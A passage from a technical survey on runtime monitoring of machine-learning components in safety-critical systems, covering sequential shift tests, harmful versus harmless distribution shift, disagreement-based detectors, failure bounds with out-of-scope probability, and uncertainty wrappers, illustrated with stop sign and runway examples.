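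A long window can also hide rare events. Aslansefat and colleagues used windows of 1,500 samples on computer network traffic that included several kinds of attack. One kind had too few samples to change the distance noticeably, and the researchers suggest a shorter window for such cases.

### Repeated tests, correlated images and many features

A test at the 5 per cent level gives a false alarm in one of every 20 ordinary windows. That may be acceptable for a single experiment, but a monitor repeats the test continually. At 10 images per second, with separate windows of 50 images, it runs 720 tests an hour and produces 36 false alarms an hour (720 × 0.05). To reduce this to one false alarm every 100 hours, the engineers must raise the limit from 0.19 to about 0.34. The monitor then misses many changes that it would have detected with the lower limit.

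These figures assume that the images in a window are independent, which consecutive video frames are not. The 120 samples in the driving simulator came from only 4 seconds of driving. If the brightness of each frame has a correlation of 0.9 with that of the frame before, 50 frames give about as much information on average brightness as

50 × (1 − 0.9) / (1 + 0.9) = 2.6 independent images.

A window of consecutive frames shows one short stretch of road, while the training set contains many roads at many times of day. When the car drives under trees for five seconds, all 50 frames are dark. The training set may include plenty of shaded roads, but the window differs greatly from the training set as a whole. Because the frames in a window are so strongly correlated, most ordinary windows would exceed the limit of 0.19.

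The calibration for the Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate avoids this problem by sampling images at random and shuffling them, but a car on the road receives images in time order. Farhad and colleagues note that such data require a sliding window, which may not supply batches at every level of accuracy.

One remedy is to sample frames less often. Taking one every 10 seconds makes them more independent, but a window of 50 frames then takes more than 8 minutes to fill. Another is to cut recorded drives from the valid context into windows of consecutive frames, measure each window's distance from the training data, and set the alarm limit so that only a small share of these windows exceeds it. This keeps the window short, but the limit will be higher because ordinary windows vary so much. Engineers could also compare frames only with training data from the same situation, such as shaded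 roads, if they have enough data for each situation.

Testing many features causes further false alarms. If the monitor tests each of 11 independent features at the 5 per cent level, the chance that at least one gives a false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹¹ = 43 per cent, which means about 310 false alarms an hour. Dividing the 5 per cent by 11 corrects for this but raises the limit for each feature to about 0.25. Averaging the distances, as the Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate does, avoids separate alarms but can hide a change in one feature, because a distance of 0.44 in that feature adds only 0.04 to the average of 11.

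The original SafeML method also compares each class separately, sorting new inputs by the class the model predicts. The German traffic sign collection has 43 classes, so a window of 50 images averages about one image per class, far too few for a comparison. If the monitor pools the classes instead, a motorway with only speed limit signs may look like a change of context.

### Tests designed for continuous monitoring

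Ordinary tests assume somebody chooses the amount of data in advance and tests once. *Sequential tests* let the monitor check after every input without accumulating false alarms. Many work like a series of fair bets against the claim that nothing has changed.

Suppose the monitor starts with a capital of 1. For each new image, it bets that the image is darker than the median training image, multiplying its capital by 1.2 if it is and by 0.8 if not. As long as nothing has changed, each result is equally likely, so the capital doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. Raising an alarm at 20 therefore keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5 per cent, however long the monitor runs. If 80 per cent of images become darker than the median when the capital is 1, it typically reaches 20 after about 30 images.

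*Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) provides this kind of guarantee for a comparison with a fixed set of historical data. Older methods, called *conformal test martingales*, add each new input to the comparison set, so after a change the set fills up with data from the new context and later inputs appear less unusual. Keeping the set fixed avoids this, but reusing the same data makes successive comparisons depend on one another. The paper's method calculates this dependence exactly and adjusts the bets for it.

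The capital in a single series of bets also usually shrinks while the data is unchanged, which delays detection of a later change. In the brightness example, it typically falls to about a billionth of its starting value after 1,000 ordinary images, and the monitor then needs about 230 images to detect the same change instead of 30. *Classifier-Based Nonparametric Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) uses a method that starts a new series of bets at every input and combines them. False alarms will eventually occur with this method, but it guarantees an average of at least 1/α inputs before one, where α is a number the engineers choose. For a monitor that runs for years, a limit on the frequency of false alarms may be more useful than a limit on the chance of ever having one.

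*Who Drifted* (2026) compares sequential tests with ordinary ones on a different task, monitoring language models that grade other models' answers. A rolling test that was not corrected for repeated use raised a false alarm on 75 per cent of the unchanged data streams from one dataset and 67 per cent from another. The sequential test raised one on about 3 per cent. A traditional change detector also raised few false alarms, but on the first dataset it detected one subtle change in only 8 per cent of streams, compared with 97 per cent for the sequential test.

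*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes two other recent methods for particular kinds of change, a weighted form of conformal test martingales that accounts for some distribution shift and a sequential method that tests only for shifts that reduce performance.

Sequential tests correct for repeated checking, but not for correlation between video frames. The fair-bet argument fails if one dark frame makes the next more likely to be dark, because the capital can then reach 20 on an ordinary shaded road. The calculation of detection delay in *Classifier-Based Nonparametric Sequential Hypothesis Testing* also assumes that inputs after the change are independent of those before it. Engineers still have to space the images out or model the correlation. At one image every 10 seconds, the 30 images in the example take five minutes. This is fast enough for a camera that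 deteriorates over months, but too slow for a car crossing into France, which needs the GPS check.

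## Deciding whether a change of context matters

Incoming data can differ from the training data without making the component less accurate, so when a monitor detects a change, engineers still have to decide whether it matters. That depends on what they mean by a "valid" context. On a strict reading, the context is valid if the conditions match those assumed in training and testing. On a performance reading, it is valid as long as the component works well enough, whatever the conditions.

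### Where the two readings disagree

The stop sign recogniser can be inside or outside its tested conditions, and its answer can be right or wrong, which gives four combinations:

| Example | Tested conditions? | Answer | Strict reading | Performance reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A German junction on a clear day; the recogniser finds the sign | Yes | Right | Accept | Accept |
| A similar German junction; the recogniser misses the sign | Yes | Wrong | Accept | Reject |
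| A French junction with a very similar sign; the recogniser finds it | No | Right | Reject | Accept |
| A Japanese junction, where the stop sign is a red triangle pointing down; the recogniser misses it | No | Wrong | Reject | Reject |

The readings disagree in the two middle rows.

Kläs and colleagues take the strict reading and count every use of the component outside the tested conditions as a failure, because nobody has evidence about how it performs there. A car can check which country it is in, but not whether the recogniser's answers there are right.

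Strict monitors reject many inputs the model handles well, which supports the performance reading. In the runway study, Dario and colleagues checked 2,212 test images against the landing cone, and about a fifth were outside it. The detector was wrong on 22 per cent of the images outside the cone and 20 per cent of those inside. The check rejected about 350 correct answers to remove about 100 wrong ones, and rejecting images at random would have done almost as well. But if most of the rejected images were only just outside the cone, the result is weak evidence about how the detector would perform on an approach from 5 nautical miles.

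Fog is a similar case. The ODD excludes it, but the detector was still right on 74 per cent of images with medium artificial fog, compared with 80 per cent of clean ones. The monitor of image statistics rejected most of the foggy images, although the detector was right on three quarters of the rejected images. Dario and colleagues consider a high rejection rate acceptable for such images because they are rare in practice, but how rare they are depends on the airport.

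During operation, the strict reading is the safer basis for permitting the component to run because the system can check it directly. The performance reading is more useful afterwards, when engineers have labelled data and must decide whether to extend the ODD, retrain the model or change nothing.

### The argument against detecting unfamiliar inputs

Guérin and colleagues make the best-known case for the performance reading. They argue that researchers adopted out-of-distribution (OOD) detection as a substitute for the real task, catching the model's errors, and then began to judge monitors by how well they detect OOD inputs. Researchers usually have labelled test data, so they can run the model on it and count the errors a monitor catches without having to decide which images are OOD.

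The experiments covered 54 scenarios, pairing each of 27 sets of unfamiliar images with two network designs. The simulated perfect detector from the first section missed errors on familiar images. It also rejected many correct answers when the unfamiliar images were altered versions of familiar ones.

The share of errors that such a detector catches depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are. Suppose 1 in 100 images shows an unknown class, and a classifier is wrong on all of these and on 5 per cent of familiar images. Out of 10,000 images, it makes 100 errors on unknown classes and 495 on familiar ones. A perfect OOD detector catches only the 100 errors on unknown classes, or 17 per cent of the total. On a test set with equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images, the same detector would catch 95 per cent of the classifier's errors.

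Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors across the 54 scenarios and found that the ranking changed with the goal. Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the network's internal values for the training data, was clearly the best at catching errors, but did not stand out at spotting unfamiliar images. It improved slightly when they built its boxes only from training images that the network had classified correctly. The average share of errors it caught rose from 75 to 77 per cent, while the share of its alarms that were justified barely changed.

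Later researchers have largely accepted the argument about evaluation. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set alarm thresholds, also counts a monitor as good if it rejects wrong predictions and accepts correct ones. Dario and colleagues found that, on ordinary runway images, their version of the box monitor caught about as many errors as the landing cone check but rejected fewer than half as many correct answers, which supports monitoring the model itself.

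The results on corrupted images suggest the opposite. With the weakest artificial noise, the detector was wrong on 32 per cent of images, and the box monitor caught only about one in eight of those errors. With the strongest noise, the detector was wrong on 82 per cent, and the box monitor caught about one in seventeen of the errors. The monitor of image statistics caught every error at both noise levels, but with the weakest noise it did so by rejecting practically every image, including the 68 per cent that the detector got right.

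A monitor should be judged by how well it detects the model's errors, but the model's internal values are not necessarily the best place to look for them.

### Harmful and harmless shift

Under the performance reading, whether a change matters for a single image depends on whether the component's answer is right. Engineers who monitor a fleet of cars or a hospital usually care about the error rate instead. They call a distribution shift *harmful* if it raises the error rate too far, and harmless (or benign) otherwise. Tests that only compare inputs can't tell harmful shifts from harmless ones. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) points out that such tests are independent of the model's performance and can therefore be too sensitive.

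*The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (Cao, 2026) tested an income prediction model from California on census data from other parts of the United States. The average inputs in Washington, DC and South Dakota differed from California's by a similar amount. The model's error rate fell from 17.1 to 14.9 per cent in Washington but rose to 27.8 per cent in South Dakota. An alarm based on the size of the difference in average inputs would have treated the two places alike.

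Engineers have to set a numerical limit for "too far" and choose the period over which they average the model's errors. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses the running risk, which is the average over all inputs since deployment. This estimate is steady but slow to react. Suppose a model has an error rate of 5 per cent for its first 9,000 inputs and 25 per cent from then on. After another 1,000 inputs, the running average is only 7 per cent. If the limit is 8 per cent, the average crosses it after about 1,600 inputs at the higher rate, even if the engineers know the correct answer for every input.

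### What inputs alone cannot reveal

When the correct answers change but the distribution of the inputs stays the same, no monitor can detect the harmful change from the inputs alone.

The proof is short. Let the inputs X₁, …, Xₙ come from a distribution P. Let Ω(x) be the correct answer to input x before the change and Ω′(x) the correct answer after it. A monitor applies some rule A to the inputs, which gives 1 for an alarm and 0 for no alarm. The model's answers, confidence scores and internal values are all calculated from the inputs, so the rule may use them too. The chance of an alarm is

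Pr(alarm) = E[A(X₁, …, Xₙ)]

where E is the average over inputs drawn from P. Neither Ω nor Ω′ appears in this expression, so the chance of an alarm is the same before and after the change. Meanwhile, the model's error rate goes from Pr(f(X) ≠ Ω(X)) to Pr(f(X) ≠ Ω′(X)), which could be a rise from 0 to 100 per cent.

A component might read German road signs and return the speed limit that applies. The yellow sign at the edge of a town marks the start of a general limit of 50 km/h. If a new law lowered that limit to 30, the signs could stay as they are. The camera images would then not change, and the component would still return 50 with high confidence at every town. A monitor that raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of windows before the new law would also raise an alarm in 1 per cent of windows after it. A longer window would not help, because the proof holds for any window length n.

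A change in the correct answers often comes with some change in the inputs. For example, traffic in the towns might slow down, and a monitor could detect that. But the slowdown would only be a side effect, which may be small or arrive late.

### Outside information

To detect such a change, the system needs information about the correct answers from somewhere other than the inputs.

Labels are the most direct source, but they often arrive late. When a hospital model predicts whether a patient will die within 14 days, the correct answer is known after at most two weeks. For the stop sign recogniser, somebody who knows the current rules has to mark the signs in recorded images. An annotator who still believed the limit in towns was 50 would mark every wrong answer as correct.

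The number of labels depends on how large a rise in the error rate the engineers want to detect. Cao gives a rough formula for the number of labelled answers needed after a change:

log A / h(r), with h(r) = r log(r/τ) + (1 − r) log((1 − r)/(1 − τ))

Here τ is the highest acceptable error rate and r is the new error rate. A is a number here, not the alarm rule above, and is chosen so that the chance of a false alarm within the first m inputs is at most m/A. For τ = 20 per cent, r = 30 per cent and A = 1,000,000, h(r) is 0.028 and the formula gives about 490 labels. If engineers label one input in every 100, they need about 49,000 inputs.

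The rate of labelling can depend on what the monitor finds. In one of Cao's methods, a shift in the inputs triggers intensive labelling, but the method raises an alarm only on the evidence of the labels. This sensibly uses the strict reading to decide when to look and the performance reading to decide whether to act. However, in the experiments the method asked for nearly every label after a harmless shift, so a car that moved permanently to France would keep needing intensive labelling even if it recognised every sign. The method also misses changes that don't affect the inputs, so Cao adds a second channel that collects labels at intervals regardless of the inputs.

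Updates to rules and maps can reveal a change before the first error. Engineers can store the version of the traffic regulations used to label the training data and compare it with the version now in force. If an entry that the component depends on has changed, the monitor raises an alarm. In the speed limit example, it would do so on the day the law took effect. This check requires an authority that publishes its changes and somebody who knows which entries affect the component. It would miss unofficial changes, such as a town putting up signs of its own design.

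Independent sensors can help if they provide information about the correct answer. For the new speed limit, an up-to-date map of legal limits would help, but a second camera would not, because its images would not change either. For the landing system, radio guidance gives a position relative to the runway, which the system can compare with the position calculated from the image. A persistent difference shows that one of the two is wrong, though not which one.

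### Tests based on disagreement

Labels are expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to detect harmful shift without them. One approach is to train a second model to predict the first one's errors. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes a method of this kind by Amoukou and colleagues, which uses the predicted errors in place of real ones. The method works only while the second model's predictions remain good after the shift.

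Another approach uses disagreement between models. Models that all do well on the training data should mostly agree on similar new data, but they can disagree on unfamiliar data because the training data no longer determines the answer. In a method called Detectron, engineers train a critic to disagree with the deployed model on the new inputs. According to *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025), the method flags a harmful shift if the critic disagrees significantly more often than it would on familiar data. The paper also corrects a flaw in how researchers train such critics when there are more than two classes, and the correction improved detection on heart disease data with five levels of severity.

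Detectron needs the original training data during operation, and it needs to train new models there. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, propose a cheaper version called D3M. The network's last layer produces a probability distribution over scores instead of one fixed set, so the monitor can draw many slightly different sets of answers from it. The procedure is:

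1. Take a batch of m familiar inputs and record the deployed model's answers.
2. Draw K alternative sets of answers and calculate the share of inputs on which each set differs from the model's answers.
3. Keep the largest share. Repeat this for many familiar batches to learn its normal range.
4. During operation, do the same for each new batch, and raise an alarm if the largest share is in the top 10 per cent of the normal range.

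For example, if familiar batches of 50 rarely give more than 8 disagreements and a new batch gives 11, the monitor raises an alarm.

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three collections where the model was known to get worse. The table gives the share of harmful shifts that each method detected. The two-sample test is an ordinary comparison of inputs that uses a classifier to distinguish old data from new.

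| Data | Batch size | Two-sample test | Detectron | D3M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, other hospitals | 10 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| Heart disease, other hospitals | 50 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Everyday photographs, newly collected | 10 | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Everyday photographs, newly collected | 50 | 0.04 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Tissue slides, other hospitals | 10 | 0.11 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Tissue slides, other hospitals | 50 | 0.59 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

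The disagreement methods did far better on the photographs, where the change in the images was subtle but the model still got worse. On the heart data with batches of 50, the plain comparison of inputs did best. D3M's results there varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.33 across ten runs.

In a separate test on hospital records, a model trained on patients from before 2018 lost almost no accuracy in later years. D3M raised few alarms, while the other methods raised more. A model trained on adults aged 18 to 52 performed clearly worse when patients of other ages were added, and every method detected the change. The first result is more useful, because avoiding alarms on harmless shifts is the reason to prefer methods based on disagreement to those based on distance.

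### What disagreement assumes

All these tests use only inputs and values calculated from them, so the proof above applies to them. The theory behind D3M explicitly assumes that the correct answers are the same in training and in operation.

Under that assumption, part of the theory is sound. If the deployed model makes more errors on the new data, it disagrees more than before with a perfect model, which always gives the correct answer and is therefore also good on the old data. If the perfect model is among those the method can consider, a harmful shift causes an increase in disagreement that the monitor can look for.

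More disagreement between the two models does not necessarily mean more errors. They may disagree on French signs because the critic is wrong and the deployed model is right. Nguyen and colleagues offer a condition under which more disagreement does imply more errors. Disagreement must rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where κ is an upper bound on how much any event's probability differs between the two input distributions, and ε is a small error allowance. But "the two models disagree" is itself an event, so its probability can't rise by more than κ. The condition can therefore never hold, and the guarantee never applies. Nguyen and colleagues also remark that their definition counts a shift as deteriorating when one is uncertain about the model's performance, which better describes what the test measures. An alarm is a good reason to collect labels, but it doesn't prove that the error rate has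 risen.

A newer test has a similar gap between theory and practice. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) proposes CALD, a test for models that take a table of labelled examples as part of their input and predict the missing answers for new rows without being trained for the task. Engineers set aside some familiar rows with known answers, called anchors. They then briefly retrain the last part of the model to stay correct on the anchors while changing its answers on the new batch. If the new rows resemble the anchors, these aims conflict, and the model's loss on the anchors stays high. If the new rows are very different, the model can change its answers there without affecting the anchors, and the loss falls, so an unusually low loss triggers the alarm.

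On 14 datasets, CALD matched or beat 15 other methods on harmful shifts and gave fewer false alarms on harmless ones. The proof that it detects shifts covers only very severe ones, and the condition it requires failed on all ten datasets where the researchers checked it. They also prove that, with K calibration batches and a chosen alarm rate α, the probability of a false alarm is at most α + 1/(K + 1), or 6 per cent for α = 5 per cent and K = 99. This bound applies when the inputs have not shifted at all; for harmless shifts, which are the difficult case, the evidence is experimental. The bound also doesn't cover the main comparison, because the researchers chose its learning rates using examples of known shifts.

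### Checking the features behind a landing prediction

A monitor can also check whether the model has found anything in the image that could support its answer. Valentin and colleagues proposed this in May 2026 for the first section's landing model, which returns four runway corners even when the image contains no runway.

The model divides each image into 256 patches and describes each patch with 384 numbers. Individual numbers have no clear meaning, so the researchers used an algorithm to find 512 recurring patterns, which they call *atoms*. Combining at most eight atoms approximates any patch. The researchers then sorted the atoms by comparing images from four sources, including a flight simulator and satellite maps. An atom active about equally often in all four is *contentful*, since all four show runways. An atom active mainly in one or two is *stylistic*, and probably reflects colours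 or textures. The contentful atoms that the researchers inspected responded to threshold markings, runway edges and the horizon.

About 82 per cent of the weight in the model's final step was on contentful atoms. This is reassuring, but the percentage doesn't distinguish good models from worse ones. A second model, trained from scratch, had 80 per cent on contentful atoms, but its average error in locating the corners was 7.4 pixels, compared with 4.4 for the first.

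The run-time check combines the atoms that are active in an image into a score:

p = σ(b + Σ βⱼ aⱼ)

where aⱼ is 1 if atom j is active and 0 if not, and σ converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. The constant b can't be positive and the weights βⱼ can't be negative, so the check starts from distrust, and each atom it finds can only raise the score. Suppose b is −4 and three atoms, for the left edge, the right edge and the threshold markings, have weights of 2, 2 and 1.5. If all three are active, the score is 0.82. If the left edge is missing, it drops to 0.38, and an engineer can see which feature caused the drop.

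The finished check used about 34 of the 512 atoms, and 78 per cent of those were contentful. To test it, Valentin and colleagues cropped the landing images in two ways, one with the runway in view and one with all four of the runway's corners outside the frame. Given one crop of each kind, the check scored the one with the runway in view higher 96 per cent of the time.

Detecting a missing runway is easier than detecting a badly placed corner, and the researchers did not compare scores for accurate and inaccurate predictions. They note that if all four image sources share a feature, such as clear skies, the method would wrongly classify atoms for that feature as contentful.

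The limit on input-only monitoring also applies to this check. About 64 per cent of the images come from airports with parallel runways, where the picture alone doesn't show which runway is meant. The researchers therefore paint a small coloured square in the corner of the image, red for the left runway, blue for the right and green for the centre. If the system painted the wrong colour, the model could accurately mark the corners of the wrong runway. Every edge and marking would be in place, so nothing in the image would cause the check to reject the answer. Detecting that error requires the landing clearance or another source that identifies the assigned runway.

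## Putting the context into the estimate of failure

To estimate how often the stop sign recogniser will fail in real cars, engineers have to combine its test results with the chance that a car is outside the valid context. Kläs and colleagues express this chance as the *out-of-scope probability*, p_OOS, which in their example is the share of stop sign encounters in which the car is outside the valid context.

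The recogniser itself involves no chance, because the same image always produces the same answer. The probabilities describe which images the camera will take.

### The failure bound

Every encounter with a stop sign happens either inside the valid context or outside it, so the total probability of failure is

P(failure) = P(failure | inside) × (1 − p_OOS) + P(failure | outside) × p_OOS

Testing provides an upper bound on P(failure | inside), which can be called p_test. No test provides a bound on P(failure | outside), so Kläs and colleagues assume the worst and set it to 1. This gives

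P(failure) ≤ p_test × (1 − p_OOS) + p_OOS

The right-hand side equals 1 − (1 − p_test)(1 − p_OOS), so an encounter counts as a success only if the car is inside the valid context and the recogniser finds the sign.

In the example, a failure means the recogniser reports no stop sign where there is one and gives no warning that its answer may be wrong. The target is a failure probability of at most 0.002, with 99.99 per cent confidence. If the car never left its valid context, the engineers could show this with 100,000 test images of stop signs and fewer than 149 misses. The observed miss rate would then be just under 0.0015, and the gap between that and 0.002 allows for chance in the choice of images.

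Now let p_OOS be 0.0005, or one encounter in 2,000. The engineers put this into the bound and solve for p_test:

p_test ≤ (0.002 − 0.0005) / (1 − 0.0005) ≈ 0.0015

Out-of-scope use takes up a quarter of the permitted risk, and the number of misses allowed in the test falls to about 106.

If p_OOS reaches 0.002, even a perfect recogniser cannot meet the target. A car that spends just one day a year in France, and passes as many stop signs that day as on any other, exceeds this threshold, with a p_OOS of 1/365, or about 0.0027.

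Assuming certain failure is probably far too pessimistic for France, where stop signs look much like German ones. Engineers can avoid this assumption by testing the recogniser on French roads and, if the results are good enough, adding France to the valid context. Trips there then no longer count towards p_OOS.

### Adding monitors and label errors

Suppose a context monitor catches 80 per cent of the encounters outside the valid context, and the car always responds safely to the alarm, for example by handing over to the driver in time. Only the other 20 per cent can then cause a failure. The out-of-scope term shrinks from 0.0005 to 0.0001, and the requirement becomes

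p_test ≤ (0.002 − 0.0001) / (1 − 0.0005) ≈ 0.0019

The safe response matters as much as the alarm. If one handover in ten failed, the monitor would prevent only 72 per cent of the out-of-scope failures.

A GPS check alone could not detect 80 per cent of the out-of-scope encounters in this example. Kläs and colleagues assume that half of them happen abroad and that GPS detects 99 per cent of those. That is 49.5 per cent of the total, and GPS can't detect the rest, such as a redesigned sign on a German street. To reach 80 per cent, the car would need another check, such as a comparison with the current sign catalogue, that catches about 61 per cent of the remaining half.

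An output check can reduce the risk inside the valid context. Engineers can measure how well it works there because the test set contains real failures. In the example, the check catches 85 of about 200 missed signs. That is 42.5 per cent, but with so few failures the lower bound at 99.99 per cent confidence is only about 30 per cent. Let d_fail be this bound and d_OOS the share of out-of-scope encounters that the context monitor catches. The full bound is then

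P(failure) ≤ p_test × (1 − p_OOS) × (1 − d_fail) + p_OOS × (1 − d_OOS)

With d_fail = 0.30 and d_OOS = 0.495, testing only has to meet a limit of 0.0025, which is looser than the overall target of 0.002 because the output check stops some of the misses. The published equation leaves out the factor (1 − p_OOS) where it subtracts the failures caught inside the valid context, which makes the bound too low by less than one in a million here. The confidence level also needs a small correction, because the argument now relies on two statistical bounds, each with a 0.01 per cent chance of being wrong. The combined confidence may therefore be as low as 99.98 per cent.

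Wrong labels in the test data have a much larger effect. If an annotator overlooks a stop sign and the recogniser misses it too, the test counts the answer as correct. Images that are hard for people are often hard for the model, so Kläs and colleagues again assume the worst, that every wrong label hides a failure, and add the share of wrong labels to the failure rate. Engineers can estimate this share by having several people label the same images, although this won't reveal mistakes that all of them make.

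The following table shows the effect of one wrong label in 1,000. The miss counts are approximate and are for a test with 100,000 images and no output check.

| Included in the argument | Required bound, perfect labels | Misses allowed | Required bound, 1 in 1,000 labels wrong | Misses allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No out-of-scope use | 0.0020 | 149 | 0.0010 | 64 |
| p_OOS = 0.0005, no monitor | 0.0015 | 106 | 0.0005 | 25 |
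| p_OOS = 0.0005, GPS check catches 49.5% | 0.0017 | 127 | 0.0007 | 44 |
| p_OOS = 0.0005, monitor catches 80% | 0.0019 | 140 | 0.0009 | 56 |

### Where p_OOS comes from

Kläs and colleagues suggest estimating p_OOS from fleet records of where cars have been, from recorded images, and from how often the authorities have changed traffic signs. They add that statistics alone are usually not enough, so experts have to supply part of the estimate.

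Use abroad is the easiest part to estimate because engineers can count it. Suppose they pick about 18,500 stop sign encounters at random from the fleet's records and find none outside Germany. They can then claim with 99.99 per cent confidence that the share abroad was below 0.0005. The encounters must be independent, so engineers can't take all the records of a few cars, because a family on holiday in Alsace may meet dozens of French stop signs in a week. The result also applies only to past customers, and the share will rise if the manufacturer starts selling to commuters who live near the border.

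Redesigned signs are harder to estimate, because a country may change its stop sign only once in several decades. Somebody has to judge how likely a redesign is, and how many junctions would have the new sign before the engineers could update the recogniser. The estimate also depends on the period it covers, since p_OOS grows as the roads change. Engineers can't count how often a car meets conditions that nobody has thought of, because they have no written limit to check the records against.

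Kläs and colleagues ask for expert estimates that are pessimistic enough for the stated confidence level. At 99.99 per cent, an expert could be too optimistic in only one of every 10,000 such judgements, and nobody has a record long enough to check that. It would be more honest to state the confidence of the test result and report the expert's figure separately, with the reasons for it.

The monitor's detection rate is similarly hard to estimate. Engineers can measure how often a detector of unfamiliar inputs raises false alarms, because they have data from inside the valid context. To measure how many out-of-scope inputs it catches, they would need a representative sample of everything outside that context, and no such sample exists. Kläs and colleagues recommend using such detectors but advise against lowering the estimate of failure because of them. Engineers can estimate the detection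 rate of a GPS check because the border is on a map and they know how accurate the receiver is. The 80 per cent in the earlier calculation is therefore only defensible if the engineers can list the kinds of out-of-scope use and say how common each one is.

### Uncertainty wrappers

So far, the failure bound has been an average over a whole fleet. The risk at a particular junction in heavy rain may be much higher, and a car that had this information could slow down. Kläs and Sembach proposed the *uncertainty wrapper* in 2019 to provide a separate estimate for each input. It is a layer of software around the model, and it doesn't need access to the model's internals. Engineers build it in four steps:

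1. They choose *quality factors* that may affect the model, such as rain, darkness or a dirty lens, and a way of measuring each one, such as a rain sensor.
2. They run the model on labelled data and train a decision tree to divide the inputs into groups with similar error rates. One group might be "more than 5 mm of rain per hour, at night".
3. They run the model on fresh data that represents the valid context, count the errors in each group, and calculate an upper bound on its error rate at a chosen confidence level.
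4. They add a scope check, which estimates the probability that the current input lies outside the valid context.

During operation, the wrapper measures the factors, finds the group and looks up its bound. It then combines that bound with the result of the scope check. The failure bound from the stop sign example also applies here, with the group's bound in place of p_test.

A poster by Kläs and Jöckel, in *Managing Uncertainty for Data-Driven Components*, illustrates the result with a recogniser that detects a 50 km/h speed limit in three different contexts. With coordinates in Mannheim and no rain, the wrapper reports an uncertainty below 0.2 per cent, at 99.99 per cent confidence. With 7 mm of rain per hour, this upper bound rises to 1.7 per cent. With coordinates in New York, the bound is 100 per cent, so the wrapper provides no assurance.

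The out-of-scope probability is above zero even when the position is inside Germany. In the stop sign example, half of out-of-scope use happens in Germany, and it would still add about 0.025 percentage points to the 0.2 per cent. Farhad and colleagues designed their distance-based score partly as an input to wrappers, but if engineers used it as p_OOS, they would count some errors twice, once in the group's bound and once in the score.

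The decision tree also creates sudden jumps in the estimate. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* gives the example of a pedestrian whose distance changes from 14.9 to 15.1 metres, which can move the input into a group with a very different bound. The study tested five smoother methods on simulated street scenes. The best of them, a random forest that averages many trees, had a slightly better overall score than the single tree. But the single tree almost never understated the error rate, while the forest often did, which is a bigger problem for a safety argument than the jumps.

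### What two studies of wrappers found

Groß, Kläs and colleagues tested an uncertainty wrapper using 1,307 series of images from the German traffic sign collection (*Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, 2023). Each series shows one sign as a car approaches it. The researchers added nine kinds of disturbance, including rain, haze, motion blur and dirt on the lens, in realistic combinations based on German weather records and street locations. They used 392 series to calibrate the wrapper and another 392 to test it, repeating each series under 28 sets of conditions.

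The model misread 7.89 per cent of the individual images. A majority vote over the images seen so far reduced the error rate to 5.57 per cent on average, and to 3.69 per cent by the tenth image. The researchers then built a wrapper for the voted answers that also took into account how many earlier images agreed with the vote. For 65.9 per cent of the answers, it gave an error bound of 0.72 per cent at 99.9 per cent confidence. If that bound is right, at least about 15 per cent of the remaining answers must have been wrong, because the average error rate was 5.57 per cent. The wrapper allows the car to treat these answers with more caution, though it does not make them more accurate.

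A simpler method is to multiply the uncertainties of successive images. Two images with an uncertainty of 8 per cent each would give a combined uncertainty of 0.64 per cent. In the tests, the estimates were badly overconfident because the same rain or dirt affects every picture of a sign, so the errors are not independent.

The calibration may suffer from the same dependence. It used many thousands of images, but they came from only 392 series, and bounds of this kind normally assume independent trials. The true confidence is therefore probably below 99.9 per cent.

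Smaller groups describe the current conditions more precisely, but each has less data from which to estimate the error rate. Groß and colleagues kept only groups with at least 200 calibration images. Even if the model makes no errors on 200 images, the upper bound on its error rate at 99.9 per cent confidence is 3.4 per cent. Lowering that bound to 0.72 per cent takes about 960 images without an error.

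*Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) applies the method to blood samples, in which small neural networks identify types of white blood cell. The wrapper estimates an uncertainty for each cell's label, and adding these up gives a range for the number of cells of each type in the sample. For example, suppose a network labels 1,000 of 5,000 cells as lymphocytes, each with an uncertainty of 1 per cent, and the other 4,000 as something else, each with an uncertainty of 0.5 per cent. The estimated range is 990 to 1,020 lymphocytes. A doctor can see from the range whether the result is precise enough for a diagnosis.

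Both studies left out the scope check because all their data came from inside the valid context. Their results therefore support the bounds for the groups, but do not show how well a wrapper detects that it is being used outside that context. For the blood test, Jöckel and colleagues suggest checking the patient's age and sex, and whether the measured values are in the usual range. All 100 donors were healthy, so a patient with a blood disease could easily be outside the valid context.

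Wrappers learn from data which conditions matter. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) instead chooses the conditions through a hazard analysis, a study of what could go wrong and why. It then connects them in a Bayesian network, a model of how probabilities depend on one another. During operation, the network uses the observed conditions to calculate the expected performance and its variance. The paper's example is object detection in a self-parking car.

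### A separate estimate for each situation

Engineers can also keep collecting evidence after the component goes into service. A car can run a new component in *shadow mode*, where it processes real images but does not affect the driving. Pooling all successes and failures into one rate is the simplest way to use the results, but it hides differences between conditions.

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose a method that keeps the conditions apart. It divides the ODD into *situations*, such as fog at dusk, and counts the component's successes and failures in each. The estimated success rate in a situation is

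E = (successes + 1) / (trials + 2)

The added numbers are a neutral starting assumption of one success and one failure, and they have little effect once there is plenty of data. The method also gives an uncertainty of 2 / (trials + 2), which is 1 with no data and approaches 0 as the number of trials grows.

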